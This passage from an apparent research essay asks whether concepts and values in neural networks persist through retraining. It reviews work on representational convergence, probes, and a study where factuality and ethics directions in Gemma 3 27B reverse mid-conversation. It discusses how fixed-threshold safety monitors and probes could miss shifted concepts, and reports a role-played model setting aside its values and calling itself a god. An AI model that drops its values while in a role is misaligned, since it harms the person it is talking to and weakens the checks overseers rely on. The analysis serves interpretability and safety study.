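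Three papers from 2026 re-examine this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wide and deep models can get higher similarity scores by chance alone. They corrected for this by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and measuring the scores without any real match. The correction lowered the correlation between language models' ability and their linear CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances, and regard this as a refinement of the hypothesis.

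*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the convergence isn't only local. The researchers linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections, then counted how many connections two models shared. This overlap also remained after the correction and generally grew with the models' ability. When the researchers required the lengths of the shared connections to match closely, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

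Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical. In a set of 1,024 items, a car's nearest neighbour may be another vehicle simply because the set contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), co-author Alexei Efros also objects that the Wikipedia captions and pictures contain similar information by design. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, replies in the same article that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals", and that the differences explain less.

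The sceptical result is less damaging for retraining, because two checkpoints of a language model both process text, and Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable as the set grew. But agreement on broad categories wouldn't be enough, because the distinction between killing a person and killing the lights is subtle. A monitor with a fixed cut-off also depends on distances, for which the evidence of convergence is weakest. None of these experiments tested concepts such as harm.

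*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to poisonous mushrooms and also to some harmless lookalikes, it could represent "poisonous" with occasional errors, or "poisonous or a lookalike" with none. Perfect agreement between two networks that share this state would not settle which of the two it represents. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks, which would make connection part of the test for representation.

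*Natural Latents* (2025) gives formal conditions that guarantee that a variable can be translated from one ontology to another. In the exact case with two observations, either observation alone must determine the variable, and the observations must be independent once its value is known. For example, the town two letters came from meets these conditions if the letters have the same postmark and nothing else in common. Harmfulness may not meet them, because a question about opening a lock and a remark that the house belongs to a neighbour can be harmless separately and suspicious together, so neither sentence alone determines harmfulness. The paper notes that variables meeting the conditions don't always exist, and that the interesting ones usually meet them only approximately.

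### Human labels and familiar worlds

A probe learns from labels that people supply, so it can find a human concept but can't reveal that the network uses a different one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines form different concepts, and that researchers are biased towards seeing human ones. They would give a neuron that tracks sentiment a new name, to remind researchers that what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined yet. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. This matters for persistence because a probe could keep working on its labelled examples while the machine's own concept came to sort other cases differently.

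Defenders of persistence can reply that some methods depend less on labels. *Asking without Telling* (2020) trained a classifier on a two-way distinction but had it first sort examples into unlabelled subclasses. In the language models BERT and ELMo, these subclasses were stable. Some matched known categories, such as whether a name refers to a person, while others, such as large and small numbers, went beyond the standard labels. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are trained without any labels. But the subclass method still starts from a distinction that researchers chose, and someone has to interpret what all these methods find.

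In Hewitt and colleagues' best example, other researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts weren't in the human vocabulary, but the grandmasters could learn them, so people may be able to check a concept even if it is unfamiliar.

Another objection is that most retraining experiments use familiar data and never give a model a deeper theory of the world. Training on tax documents or medical text adds knowledge, but it doesn't change the model's basic concepts the way replacing atoms with quantum states would. Even a model that predicts well may lack the deeper theory. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen. But when the researchers tested how it extrapolated from a small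 amount of new data, it showed no tendency towards Newton's mechanics, and the force law implied by its predictions made no sense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data. That paper compares such a model to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, rather than Newton, who explained them.

If networks improve their predictions without replacing their basic concepts, ontological crises should be rare, and the retraining experiments cover the changes that actually occur. This argument is reasonable for models like the ones in those experiments. It doesn't apply to a system that does find a deeper theory, and results from a single transformer of about GPT-2's size are weak evidence about much larger models.

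### Values that are not features

Perhaps the most basic objection is that a value may not be a feature at all. Chalmers points out that a system's concepts don't reveal its goals. Values also show up in trade-offs. Two models could have identical features for honesty and kindness, yet one would tell a patient bad news plainly and the other would soften it. The models differ in how much weight each consideration gets, which no probe for honesty or kindness would measure. Retraining could change that weighting and leave both features as they were.

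The defender can accept this and still argue that values depend on features. A model that can't tell kind from unkind can't weigh kindness, so losing that feature is evidence of losing the value, even if keeping it proves little. Interventions also suggest that features are more than inputs. Capping activations along the Assistant Axis, for example, changed how often models gave harmful answers. The critic can answer that an intervention may change behavior by disrupting something the behavior depends on, even if the value isn't located there, just as cutting a car's fuel line changes where the car ends up. To locate a value, researchers would have to show that an intervention changes choices across many situations in the way a change of priorities would.

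### Directions that reverse within a conversation

All these arguments assume that a direction has one meaning at each checkpoint. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* gives reason to doubt this. The researchers told the chat model Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. True and false answers then swapped sides along a factuality direction, and the same happened with an ethics direction.

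Such directions might just encode which answer the model expects to give, so the researchers fitted a new factuality direction on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt, which meant it had to work in both. In some longer conversations, the new direction still reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. In one, the model's scripted lines made spiritual claims about chakras and ended with it calling itself a god. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 percent to 0, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent. The researchers didn't report the same check for the ethics direction, so its reversal is weaker evidence.

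A concept can therefore stop sorting cases as it did before, even without further training. A developer who compares two checkpoints only on short prompts could find perfect agreement and miss a difference that appears after several turns. Steering along a direction also sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so the result of a test for connection can depend on where in the conversation it is run.

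The researchers suggest that the model was playing a role and hadn't changed what it knew, an interpretation more favourable to persistence. When the model read a script in which two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with each speaker. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. A critic could reply that a model still acts while it is in a role, so a value it sets aside during a conversation doesn't protect the person it is talking to. The reversals were also stronger in larger models, and the version with 4 billion weights showed little change. But the study covered only a few conversations, and it didn't establish that the reversed representations caused the model's answers.
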